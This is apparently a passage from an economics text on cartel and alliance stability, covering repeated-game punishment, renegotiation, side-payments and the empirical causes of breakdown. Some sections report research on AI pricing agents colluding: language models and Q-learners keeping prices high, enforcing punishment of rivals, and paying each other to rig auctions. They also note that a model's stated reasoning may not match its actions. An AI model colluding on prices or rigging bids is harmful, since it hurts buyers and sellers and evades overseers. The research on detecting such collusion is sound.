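Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s met these conditions quite well. The railroads belonged to a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the cartel's prices. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railroads switched between collusion and competition. According to Green and Porter, he estimated that a price war had about a 2.5% chance of starting each week and lasted about ten weeks. On average, that is 40 weeks of collusion followed by ten of war, or about one war a year.

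Porter's result shows that the railroads switched, but not what caused the price wars. Rotemberg and Saloner, whose theory predicts that high demand strains a cartel, had also cited these railroads as evidence. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested both theories on the cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, accounted for the cost of other transport and shocks to the commodity markets, which Porter had left out. They found that unexpected shocks in those markets, not cycles in demand, set off the unstable periods. This also seems to fit Green and Porter's account better, since members are less likely to mistake a fall in demand for cheating if they expected it.

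Sugar refiners in the United States found a way to rely less on price wars. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the refiners' cartel, the Sugar Institute. The Institute got the refiners to adopt the same business practices, but did not fix prices or output. The shared practices made price cuts easier to see, because a refiner could no longer hide a discount so easily in the other terms of a sale.

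At the meetings, refiners settled what the agreement meant in new situations, explained unusual actions before others took them for cheating, and decided whether someone had cheated. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Genesove and Mullin take this as evidence that the formal theory of collusion is missing something, since in that theory the threat of harsh punishment prevents all cheating in equilibrium.

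The Green and Porter model does suggest why the meetings were valuable. Suppose that by talking, the two agents in the earlier example could cut false alarms from 10% of cooperative rounds to 2%. Wars of three rounds would then be enough to deter cheating, and each agent would earn an average of 2.89 a round instead of 2.43. This assumes that talk is informative, but a cheat will also say that it is innocent. The Institute's standard practices may have mattered because they gave the refiners something to check each other's explanations against.

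### The temptation to forgive

If members can talk, they can also agree to call off a punishment. In the four-round example, a price war costs each agent 5.25. When the price falls, both know that neither has cheated, and both would gain by skipping the war. But if they expect to skip it every time, the threat of a war no longer deters cheating, and the arrangement collapses.

Even when an agent has cheated, the victim may want to forgive it. Under grim trigger, neither agent gains by abandoning the punishment alone, but both gain if they abandon it together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who believe cooperation can last are unlikely to give it up forever because one of them cheated once. One would propose starting again, and the other would accept. An agent that foresees this has less reason to keep to the agreement.

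Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leaves both players preferring a different situation that the same agreement provides for. Grim trigger fails this test because both players would rather start over after a defection. Their main result is that an agreement between two patient players can pass if each player can be punished in a way that gives the punisher at least its usual payoff and leaves the cheat worse off than usual, even if the cheat responds as well as it can.

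The prisoner's dilemma has such a punishment. After A cheats, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperation. With δ again at 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each agent.

- A has no reason to cheat. It would get 5 now, and the round of penance and everything after it would be worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. The total is 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is less than 30.
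- If A has cheated, it has a reason to accept the penance. If it defected instead, it would get 1 and face the same penance a round later, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3, which is less than 27.
- B has no reason to forgive. The penance gives B 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, and forgiving would give it 30.

Cooperation can therefore survive renegotiation if the cheat compensates its victim. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof and fixed it with slightly stricter conditions. The example does not depend on the proof, because each choice can be checked directly with the sums above.

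Even permanent mutual defection passes the weak test, because that agreement never offers the players anything better. Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test that allows comparison with other agreements, but in some games no agreement passes it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the talks themselves, with a fixed chance after each round that one player gets to propose a new plan. In a model like this, players may be able to keep a punishment that hurts them both if proposing to drop it leaves the proposer worse off.

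Penance works only if the players know who cheated. They cannot learn this from a low market price, and in Green and Porter's model they could not single out a culprit anyway. Such a cartel can punish cheating only with a price war, which hurts every member and which every member would like to call off. The refiners of the Sugar Institute used their meetings to look into suspected cheating, so they were better placed to respond to the offender alone.

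### High prices that nobody defends

If a cartel depends on punishment, high prices alone don't show that one exists. Firms might also charge high prices because they misjudge their market or have never tried charging less. Tran and Yu point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) that most evidence of collusion between AI agents still measures how high prices or profits are.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early study of collusion between pricing programs, looked for punishment in a simulated market with two firms that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much each price will earn in each situation. It tries prices at random while it learns and updates the table from its profits. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price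 and to punish a rival that undercut them. Other economists have since argued that such high prices can be a by-product of how the programs learn.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models play the same game in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first posted in 2024, published in 2026). Their agents also kept prices above the competitive level. The evidence that the agents punished each other was partly a correlation between each firm's price and its rival's previous price, and partly what the agents wrote, which included talk of price wars. Tran and Yu object that prices also move together when each firm only maximizes its current profit, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its actions.

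To test for punishment directly, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including the agents, their histories and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for a single period, usually by cutting its price by 10%, then let both markets run. If both firms charge 1.81 and the forced agent drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original. Only the forced cut differs between the two markets, so it must have caused the response. The comparison is noisier for models that OpenAI runs on its own servers, where two copies with no forced cut gave the same answer only 23–45% of the time.

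When a rival cuts its price, a firm that cares only about current profit does best to lower its own price somewhat, so doing so is not necessarily punishment. In this game, such a firm lowers its price by 29–44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the rival's cut is unprofitable. As a check, they told one language model to hold the monopoly price and punish cuts, and their test detected the punishment.

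The table gives results for pricing agents that each faced a copy of themselves. Qwen3-0.6B is a small open language model. The trained versions are from the first training run of each kind. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Agent | Price level | Share of a cut the rival followed | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 130% | No |
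| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | 0% | Yes |
| Trained against itself | 0.06 | 0% | Unclear |
| Trained against a copying rival | 1.17 | 0% | Yes |
| Trained against a cheating rival | 1.16 | 100% | No |

The Q-learning result agrees with Calvano and colleagues. In Tran and Yu's other market, however, where traders with private information about an asset place orders for it, Q-learners did not punish. Large orders move the price against all the traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. The Q-learners went 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when one was forced to trade more, it gained and its rival did not react. Q-learners set to count only the current period's payoff traded even less, though future punishment could not deter them. Tran and Yu attribute the low trading to a flaw in learning, in which the programs stop trying large orders after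 some lose money by bad luck.

### What training teaches a pricing agent

Without training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Tran and Yu trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. When it trained against a copy of itself, it learned to set its price half a unit above its cost, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival did. The copy never cheated systematically, so the model had no chance to learn how to respond to cheating.

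Against a rival that played tit for tat by copying its last price, the model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level, because the rival copied every cut and this lowered the model's later profit. But this rival never cut first, and the model never learned to respond to a cut. When Tran and Yu paired the model with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Either could have raised its profit by undercutting the other, since neither would have responded. All three training runs gave this result.

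The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the periods. Only a costly price war would stop it, and only for ten periods. The model learned to match the rival's last price, which amounts to tit for tat, rather than to fight a price war. Paired with a copy of itself, it too charged about twice its cost, and it earned almost the same profit as the model trained against the copying rival. This time, though, when either copy cut its price by 10%, the other matched the full cut, and most of the reduction remained eight periods later, so the cut lost money.

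Both pairs charge about the same price and earn about the same profit, but only the second pair has a cartel in Tran and Yu's sense. In the first pair, each agent behaves as if the other would punish a price cut, though it would not, so the high price is likely to last only until one of them tries a cut and earns more. In the second, an agent that tries a 10% cut loses profit and has a reason to return to the high price. An overseer could perhaps end the first arrangement just by making the agents experiment more, but that would be less likely to work on the second.

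Even the second arrangement was fragile. Tran and Yu repeated the training with nine different random seeds, and the copies enforced their high price in only four runs, two of them narrowly. In three others the price was high but a 10% cut was profitable, and in the last two the copies fell into a price war. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Small cuts also escaped punishment. Because the copies charged more than the monopoly price, a cut of up to 5% was profitable even if the rival matched it, while a cut of 20% lost money.

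The model did not learn to respond to cheating with a price war because it hardly ever tried one. Each training run contained roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, and only 5 to 23 of them were price wars. Fighting a price war early in a game would have earned more than matching the cheater's price cut, but reinforcement learning cannot reward an action that the model does not take. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of these responses with a price war during training, the model learned to fight price wars in all four runs. In three of them, though, its copies did so only in situations similar to those where training had forced a price war.

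Prompted language models, which had no such training, rarely punished cheating. Of nine that set prices, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did. It fully matched a rival's 10% price cut, but not when told to consider only the current period. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other pricing agents mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

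Many of the prompted agents seemed to take their prices from the numbers in the prompt instead of from the market. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, multiplying the currency unit by ten changed the price level of six of the seven agents they tried, although this does not affect any firm's incentives. Fish and her co-authors had taken a correlation as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a model instructed to consider only current profit, which has no reason to discourage future cheating.

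These results cover two simplified markets, and the models Tran and Yu trained have at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems. GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they tested at high reasoning effort, and only in the pricing game. The test forces a deviation for one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. Tran and Yu warn against concluding that language models cannot collude. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to fight the price war against the cheating rival in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount.

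## Side-payments and the division of the gains

Punishment deters a member only if that member has enough to lose. In most of the examples so far, both agents gain equally from cooperating. Real partners often gain very different amounts, and the one that gains less may cheat while the alliance is still worth a great deal to the other. The other can then offer a side-payment, a transfer that changes what the receiver wants to do. Side-payments can keep an alliance going after one member's own benefit has become too small to keep that member cooperating.

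### Paying a partner to stay

The table below shows example payoffs for two agents, each with a δ of 0.5. The last column gives the smallest payoff from mutual cooperation at which grim trigger deters an agent from cheating, calculated from the condition R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

| | Both cooperate (R) | It cheats alone (T) | Both defect (P) | Minimum needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
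| **B** | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

A needs at least 3 a round to keep cooperating but gets only 2, so it defects. B can foresee this and defects too, so together they earn 2 a round instead of 7.

Now suppose B pays A at the end of every round in which A has cooperated. A needs a payment of at least 1 to reach 3, and B can give up to 1.5 and still keep at least 3.5, so any payment from 1 to 1.5 keeps both agents in the alliance. Together they need 6.5 a round and the alliance yields 7, which leaves 0.5 to bargain over. If B earned only 4 from mutual cooperation, the alliance would yield 6, and no payment could keep both agents in it.

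No court enforces B's promise to pay, so it must be self-enforcing as well. Once A has cooperated, B could keep the money. If A responds by defecting forever, B saves one payment, x, but loses 4 − x in every later round. At a δ of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as one present round, so B does at least as well by paying if x is no more than 4 − x, which means x can be at most 2. Every payment between 1 and 1.5 meets this condition.

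The timing of the payment also matters. If B paid at the start of each round, A could take the money and cheat. With an advance of 2, cheating would bring A 7 in that round, plus later rounds worth 1, a total of 8. Cooperating would bring it 4 a round, which is also worth 8. An advance of less than 2 would therefore fail, whereas a payment of 1 is enough if it comes afterwards. B could still afford 2, but paying in advance at least doubles what it has to pay.

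### Three members and no stable division

When an alliance has three or more members, some of them can leave together and share whatever they can gain without the rest. A division of the whole alliance's gains is in the core if no group of members could do better by leaving in this way. In some alliances the core is empty, so under any division some group has a reason to break away.

The standard example is the three-player majority game. Three agents have 1 unit to divide, and any two of them can take all of it. An agent alone gets nothing. Let the shares be a, b and c. For no pair to gain by leaving, each pair must already have at least 1:

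a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1.

Any two of the three members can take the whole gain of 1, so a stable division must give every pair at least 1. If the shares are a, b and c, then a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares must total at least 1.5. There is only 1 to divide, so the core is empty. Even under an equal split, any two members hold only two thirds between them and could take the whole.

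One round of counter-offers could go like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to share equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C offers B a better deal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A offers C a better deal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both members who make each new deal gain from it. After the third line, two members again share equally, as at the start, but now B is the one with nothing. B can offer A or C 0.6, and the bidding continues. No division would stop it, because whenever a member has a positive share, the other two have less than 1 between them and could both gain by dropping that member and splitting the full amount.

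The trouble arises because any two members can do without the third. In *Computational Game Theory*, Dán (2025) varies how much a pair can take, keeping the total for all three at 1. If a pair can take less than two thirds, many divisions are stable. At exactly two thirds, only the equal split is stable, and above two thirds no division is. An alliance of three is therefore safer if each member adds something that the other two would lose by excluding it.

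Another way to restore stability is to make some members indispensable. In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe four parties that divide $100 million by vote. When the rules require an 80% majority, every winning group needs both A and B. Any division that gives all the money to those two is then in the core, because C and D, though left with nothing, can't win without them.

An alliance can hold in practice even when the core is empty. *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014) reports an experiment on a three-player game with an empty core, in which three-way outcomes were still the most likely. This may be because people look ahead. In the majority game, B might refuse C's offer of 0.6 because A could win C back at once and leave B with nothing. Under the core, every profitable departure counts as a threat, even if the new alliance would soon collapse.

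### Departures that would last

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. For an agreement between them to hold, it must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would break it alone. Several players might also arrange to break it together. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group can gain by a joint departure that is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within it would want to depart again.

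The last condition distinguishes coalition-proof equilibrium from the older strong equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. A strong equilibrium must withstand every joint departure that benefits those who take part. Moreno and Wooders (1996) call this requirement too strong, because some of those departures would not last.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together. But it is coalition-proof, because each would then want to defect from the new agreement, so talking does not help them cooperate.

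In other games talk changes the outcome, and it can make cooperation harder. In the earlier two-round example, the threat of a feud worth −2 to each agent made cooperation possible in round 1. Neither agent would stop fighting alone, but two that can talk would agree to switch together to ordinary defection, which gives them 1 each, and neither would break that agreement. The feud is therefore not coalition-proof. An agent that expects this agreement has no reason to cooperate in round 1. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to cooperation in games with a known end and to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce.

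Coalition-proofness does not identify a stable division in the majority game. When B and C leave A, the test checks only whether B or C alone would break their new deal. A's counter-offer to C does not count, because A is not part of the departing group, even though the prospect of it might make B hesitate to leave.

### Why large gains can go with small agreements

A member can also leave and keep enjoying the benefits the others produce. If a cartel holds the price up, a firm outside it can sell as much as it likes at that price. Economists call a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

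Barrett applied this test to treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through his model for ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, which benefit all ten, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that maximize their joint benefit, while each of the others maximizes its own.

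| Countries that sign | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty with three signatories is stable. A signatory gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, and a fourth country would lower its payoff from 6,200 to 5,600 by joining. If all ten countries sign, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. The three-country treaty captures only 12% of the possible gain.

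Side-payments do not make this treaty any larger. Three signatories could afford to pay a fourth the 600 it would lose by joining, and each of the three would still be better off. But each would then have 5,400 and could get 6,200 by leaving. To keep four countries in, the treaty would have to give each at least 6,200, or 24,800 in all, and it yields only 22,400. As in the majority game, the claims add up to more than the total available. Payments would work only if the first three countries had bound themselves to stay.

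In this model the stable treaty always has three members if there are at least three countries. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), the number is larger when the gains from cooperation are smaller. Suppose cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If 150 countries all cooperated, each would gain 446, yet only two will sign. Those two get 2 each, and if one left, the other would stop cooperating because it would get −1 alone. A third country would get 5 if it joined, but it gets 6 as an outsider.

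Now suppose cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country, including itself, 1. If all 150 countries cooperate, each gains only 1. All of them will still sign, because each knows that its departure would end the treaty, since the remaining 149 would gain nothing by continuing.

A treaty with small gains holds together because its members can credibly threaten to abandon it if one country leaves. When the gains are large, the remaining members still do well without that country, so they keep cooperating and the free rider goes unpunished.

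Repeated dealings can solve this through grim trigger, which works for any number of members, but only if they don't renegotiate the punishment. In the ten-country example, FAO calculates that grim trigger would sustain full cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/2. Farrell and Maskin argued that it invites renegotiation, however, and their remedy of making the cheat compensate its victims works less well in a larger group. Suppose cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country, itself included, 3. While the cheat cooperates alone as penance, each victim gets 3. With two countries, forgiving the cheat would bring its victim only 2, so the victim insists on the penance. With three, forgiving would bring each victim 5, so they forgive. Barrett shows that in this version of the game no other strategy that survives renegotiation can hold more members together.

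These models assume identical countries, and the results depend on the form of costs and benefits. In one version that FAO reports, a stable treaty can include any number of countries, from none to all. Barrett also warns against applying the theory to illegal cartels, whose members may not be able to meet openly and renegotiate. A price war could be a more credible threat among such firms because they could not easily negotiate an end to it.

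Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett argues that it fits his theory because a ban was worth so much to industrial countries that they would have adopted one anyway, so the treaty itself added less. Poorer countries needed a reason to join, and Barrett thinks side-payments were necessary to provide one. As with A and B at the start, a payment can help because the parties gain different amounts. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay out.

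### Promises that leave the parties worse off

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is free and everyone's rights are clear, the parties will agree on whatever gives them the largest total. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published 2005) showed that this can fail even when everyone knows all the payoffs and every promise is binding. In its model, each player first announces what it will pay the others for each possible outcome, and then they play the game once.

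In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if each agent promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each agent gets 3. An agent that defects alone gets 5 but pays 2, so it also ends up with 3 and gains nothing by defecting.

But A can do better by making a different promise. It offers B only 1.1 for cooperating, and it also promises to pay B 2 if A itself cooperates, which returns the money B has promised it. The payoffs become:

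| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1.9, 4.1 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A now does better to defect whatever B does, and B's best reply is to cooperate. A gets 3.9 and B gets 1.1, instead of 3 each, so the total falls from 6 to 5. B accepts being cheated because A pays B slightly more than B would get from mutual defection.

B can make the same move. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure by being the only one to make promises. With two players, no outcome lasts unless each gets at least their solo payoff. Here the solo payoffs are 4 each, a total of 8, but mutual cooperation yields a total of only 6, so promises cannot sustain it. If T were 4 instead of 5, the solo payoffs would be 3 each and promises could sustain cooperation.

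In the prisoner's dilemma, even the lopsided result is better for both players than mutual defection. But Jackson and Wilkie give a game in which promises of payment prevent a good outcome that the players could otherwise reach. The best equilibrium of that game gives each player 2. If players can promise payments, each can steer play towards an outcome that gives it 3 and the other nothing, so neither will settle for less than 3. The largest total available is 4, so they cannot both get 3, and no equilibrium of the original game survives.

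Whether side-payments can sustain collusion between firms depends on how the firms compete. Suppose two firms with no costs can earn a monopoly profit of 25 between them. When they compete on price, each can promise to pay the other 12.5 if it undercuts the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts would take almost 25 and pay out half, so it gains nothing, and Jackson and Wilkie find that collusion can last. When the firms instead choose how much to produce, one can pay the other 4 to produce nothing and keep 20. Both would want at least 20, so no division of the 25 will satisfy them.

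A third player makes good outcomes easier to support. With two players, B can cancel A's commitment by promising to repay whatever A would forfeit by breaking it. If A has promised the same forfeit to both B and C, B would have to repay twice what it receives to cancel the commitment. The third player needs no stake in the game and can just hold deposits. This advantage largely disappears if groups of players can make promises together, because two of the three could then act as one.

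*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating promises preserve more efficient equilibria, of a certain type, than simultaneous promises do. Jackson and Wilkie had thought that taking turns would make little difference, provided each player could answer the other. Both analyses rely on binding promises, which an illegal cartel would have to back with a deposit or a reputation.

### Payments between AI agents

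Programs that bid in online auctions could pay one another automatically. *Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyzes learning agents whose owners decide in advance how much the agents will pay one another for each outcome. The agents then play many rounds and adjust their choices based on what they earn, including payments. In the long run, each agent does about as well as if it had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight.

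Without payments, such agents learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Kolumbus and colleagues use an uneven version in which mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 and mutual defection earns each 1 (payoffs here are multiplied by three). If the first agent defects alone, it gets 6 and its partner gets 0. The first agent's owner can have it pay the partner slightly more than 1 whenever the partner cooperates. The partner then learns to cooperate and the first agent learns to defect, leaving the first with almost 5 and the partner with just over 1. Both earn more than under mutual defection, though the partner gains very little.

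Payments between bidders can reduce the seller's revenue in an auction. Suppose two agents bid repeatedly for items worth 10 to one and 6 to the other, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, the first agent wins and pays 6. But it can pay the other a tiny amount to bid zero. The other would have won nothing anyway, so it learns to accept, and the seller gets nothing. If the winner instead pays its own bid, the first agent's best offer is 3, half of what the item is worth to the other. Both agents then gain, and the seller earns less but more than zero.

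This collusion works without punishment because each agent responds only to what it earns in each round. A forced-deviation test like Tran and Yu's, which checks for retaliation, might therefore miss it. An overseer would have to look for the payments, which may happen outside the auction. Stopping them would remove the low bidder's reason to bid zero, but Kolumbus and colleagues note that earlier work found some tacit collusion among learning agents in second-price auctions without payments.

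These are theoretical results about simple learners. Language models can also negotiate their own terms, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes such agreements as largely unexplored. The paper introduces ways for language-model agents to sign contracts and tests how they affect the agents' behaviour. It argues that a bare promise from such an agent is worth little, because people can start and stop copies of it at will, and it may never acquire a reputation to protect.

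The paper also cites economists who expect AI agents to lower bargaining costs so much that they will reach highly efficient agreements. Jackson and Wilkie's results are a reason for caution, since their players have no bargaining costs and can still end up with less than they could have had. After two agents sign a contract, each may make further promises that undo part of it. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a contract that rules out any other contract between the parties, which would require someone able to enforce the ban.

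## New entrants, shifts in power and a goal achieved

Stigler thought that cartels fail mainly because their members cheat. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) checked this against many studies of real cartels. Cheating was common, but new competitors and open disagreement over how to adapt the agreement to new conditions each ended more cartels than cheating did.

### How long cartels last

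In the statistical studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. Many cartels broke up within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades. They also used detailed histories of 50 separate cartels in 19 industries. The median cartel in these histories lasted six years, but a few very durable ones raised the average to 14 years. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

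*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a later study by the same economists, covers 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union convicted after 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven.

Even a cartel's members may not know when it has ended. Makers of organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals, fell out around 1992. Two of them later thought that one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third thought the same cartel had just been working badly.

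All these figures come from discovered cartels, which biases them in both directions. A cartel that collapses after a few months may never attract the authorities' attention, so the average duration of convicted cartels is probably higher than the average for all cartels. Historians also tend to pick industries with a long or eventful record of collusion. But the authorities cut short most of the 81 cartels, and some of those would have gone on for years. Nobody knows whether undetected cartels lasted longer or shorter than those that were discovered.

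The 81 cartels colluded for a total of 654 years. In that time, cheating ended six of them and growing outside competition ended seven, a combined rate of about 2% a year. If that rate stayed constant and nothing else ended cartels, the average cartel would last roughly 50 years. The true rate must be higher, because cartels that cheating destroyed early are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

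### What ended them

The table gives the causes of breakdown in four of the samples. Some cartels in the first row broke down for more than one reason, so the percentages in that row add up to more than 100%.

| Cartels studied | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitute products | War and other outside shocks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 international, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% | 50% | included in shocks |
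| 71 international, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 50 from industry histories | about a third | over a third | 15% | just over 10% |
| 81 convicted after 1990 | 7% | 9% | – | 81% |

In two further samples, covering 1819 to 1964, cheating or disagreement accounted for 44% and 59% of breakdowns. The statistical studies count secret price cuts and open quarrels over market shares in the same category, so these figures support Stigler less than they seem to. In the industry histories, which separate the two, cheating ended only three of the 50 cartels, while failed bargaining ended about a quarter. Many of the 81 convicted cartels also tolerated some cheating for years without breaking up.

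The last row mostly reflects how Levenstein and Suslow found their cartels, since all of them were convicted. The 81% includes 17 cartels that ended when a member confessed in return for leniency. In those cases, the member had chosen to defect and used the authorities to do it.

### Competitors from outside

When all members of a cartel keep to the high price, other firms have a reason to enter the market. Members can punish one another for cheating, but a newcomer is not part of their agreement, and it takes the most business from them while they keep their prices high. Entry therefore reduces their profits from cooperating more than it would reduce their profits from competing, so they gain less from the cartel even if none of them cheats.

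New entrants can break a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% by 1993, and in 1994 the members of the vitamin B6 cartel decided to give it up. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could easily start producing salt.

The longer a cartel lasts, the more time outsiders have to respond. Levenstein and Suslow report an estimate that a cartel in its tenth year was 28–48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Bargaining, by contrast, may get easier with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a working cartel in 1894. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years.

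A cartel can fight a newcomer by cutting prices. Merchant shipping cartels sometimes halved their prices to the ports a new line had chosen to serve, typically for about three months. This worked against small lines that were short of money. Other cartels got governments to keep competitors out, for example through duties on cheap imports.

The cartel can also invite the newcomer to join, but then the existing members have to give up some of their sales, and they may not agree on how much each gives up. Levenstein and Suslow classify this kind of breakdown as failed bargaining, so the share of breakdowns caused by new competitors is probably higher than the figure of over a third.

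### Agreements that no longer fit

An agreement can go out of date even without newcomers. Demand changes, one member finds a cheaper way to produce, or another builds a factory. The shares that everyone once accepted then seem unfair to somebody, and renegotiating them puts the whole agreement at risk.

Successful cartels often settled in advance what to do when sales didn't match the agreed shares. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its share in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its share. So companies had little to gain from extra sales, and nobody had to decide whether a company that oversold had cheated or just been lucky.

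A third of the 81 convicted cartels had such a compensation rule. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how it and other features affected the risk that a cartel would end before the authorities acted against it, including by confession. Cartels with a compensation rule had about one seventh of the risk of those without one. Cartels that had punished a member had about four times the risk of those that had not.

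The second result is consistent with the theory that the threat of punishment deters cheating, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Levenstein and Suslow think that nearly all of the cartels relied on such a threat. But the result counts against the idea, implied by Green and Porter's model, that price wars are a normal part of a healthy cartel. Cartels that punished were often quarrelling over the cartel's terms, which a price war could not settle. The estimates also don't prove that a compensation rule makes a cartel last, because members that trust each other may find it easier to agree on one.

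### How reliable military allies are

A defensive alliance is a promise to help in a future war, when helping may bring heavy losses. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds, reports that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. Earlier research was more pessimistic, partly because it defined a broken promise differently. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, or don't require the ally to fight, so a state may stay out of its partner's war without breaking its promise.

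*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data behind the 75% figure to cover 1816 to 2003 and found that states honoured only 50% of their commitments. The rate differed sharply between earlier and later periods. FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, also describes the rate in recent studies as low.

Neither figure is the chance that a typical ally would keep its word, because attackers prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to help. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and 20 are shaky, and that attackers challenge 5% of the firm ones and 40% of the shaky ones. That makes four firm alliances and eight shaky ones. If only the firm allies help, researchers will find that states honour a third of their commitments, although 80% of all the alliances would have held.

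Other kinds of selection push the figure up. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* notes that leaders have to give things up to form an alliance, and that theorists have inferred from this that those who form one are likely to honour it. Some governments also promise less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that alliances among democracies more often included a duty to consult one another in a crisis, which is much easier to fulfil than a duty to fight.

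If leaders mostly sign what they expect to honour, something must have changed by the time they break their word. Long, in *A Winning Proposition?*, follows Leeds in arguing that the decision to do so depends on changes since the alliance began. Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), which studies why states break off alliances early, also points to changes that affect an alliance's value to a member. Walt's *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997) says the most obvious cause is a change in the threat that brought the allies together.

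### A partner that will be stronger tomorrow

An alliance can break before a change happens if its members see the change coming. Suppose A and B share an income worth 100 in total, of which 10 arrives this year and 90 in later years. Either can start a fight, and the winner takes all the income from then on. Each would win a fight today with probability 0.5, but by next year A will have grown strong enough to win with probability 0.9.

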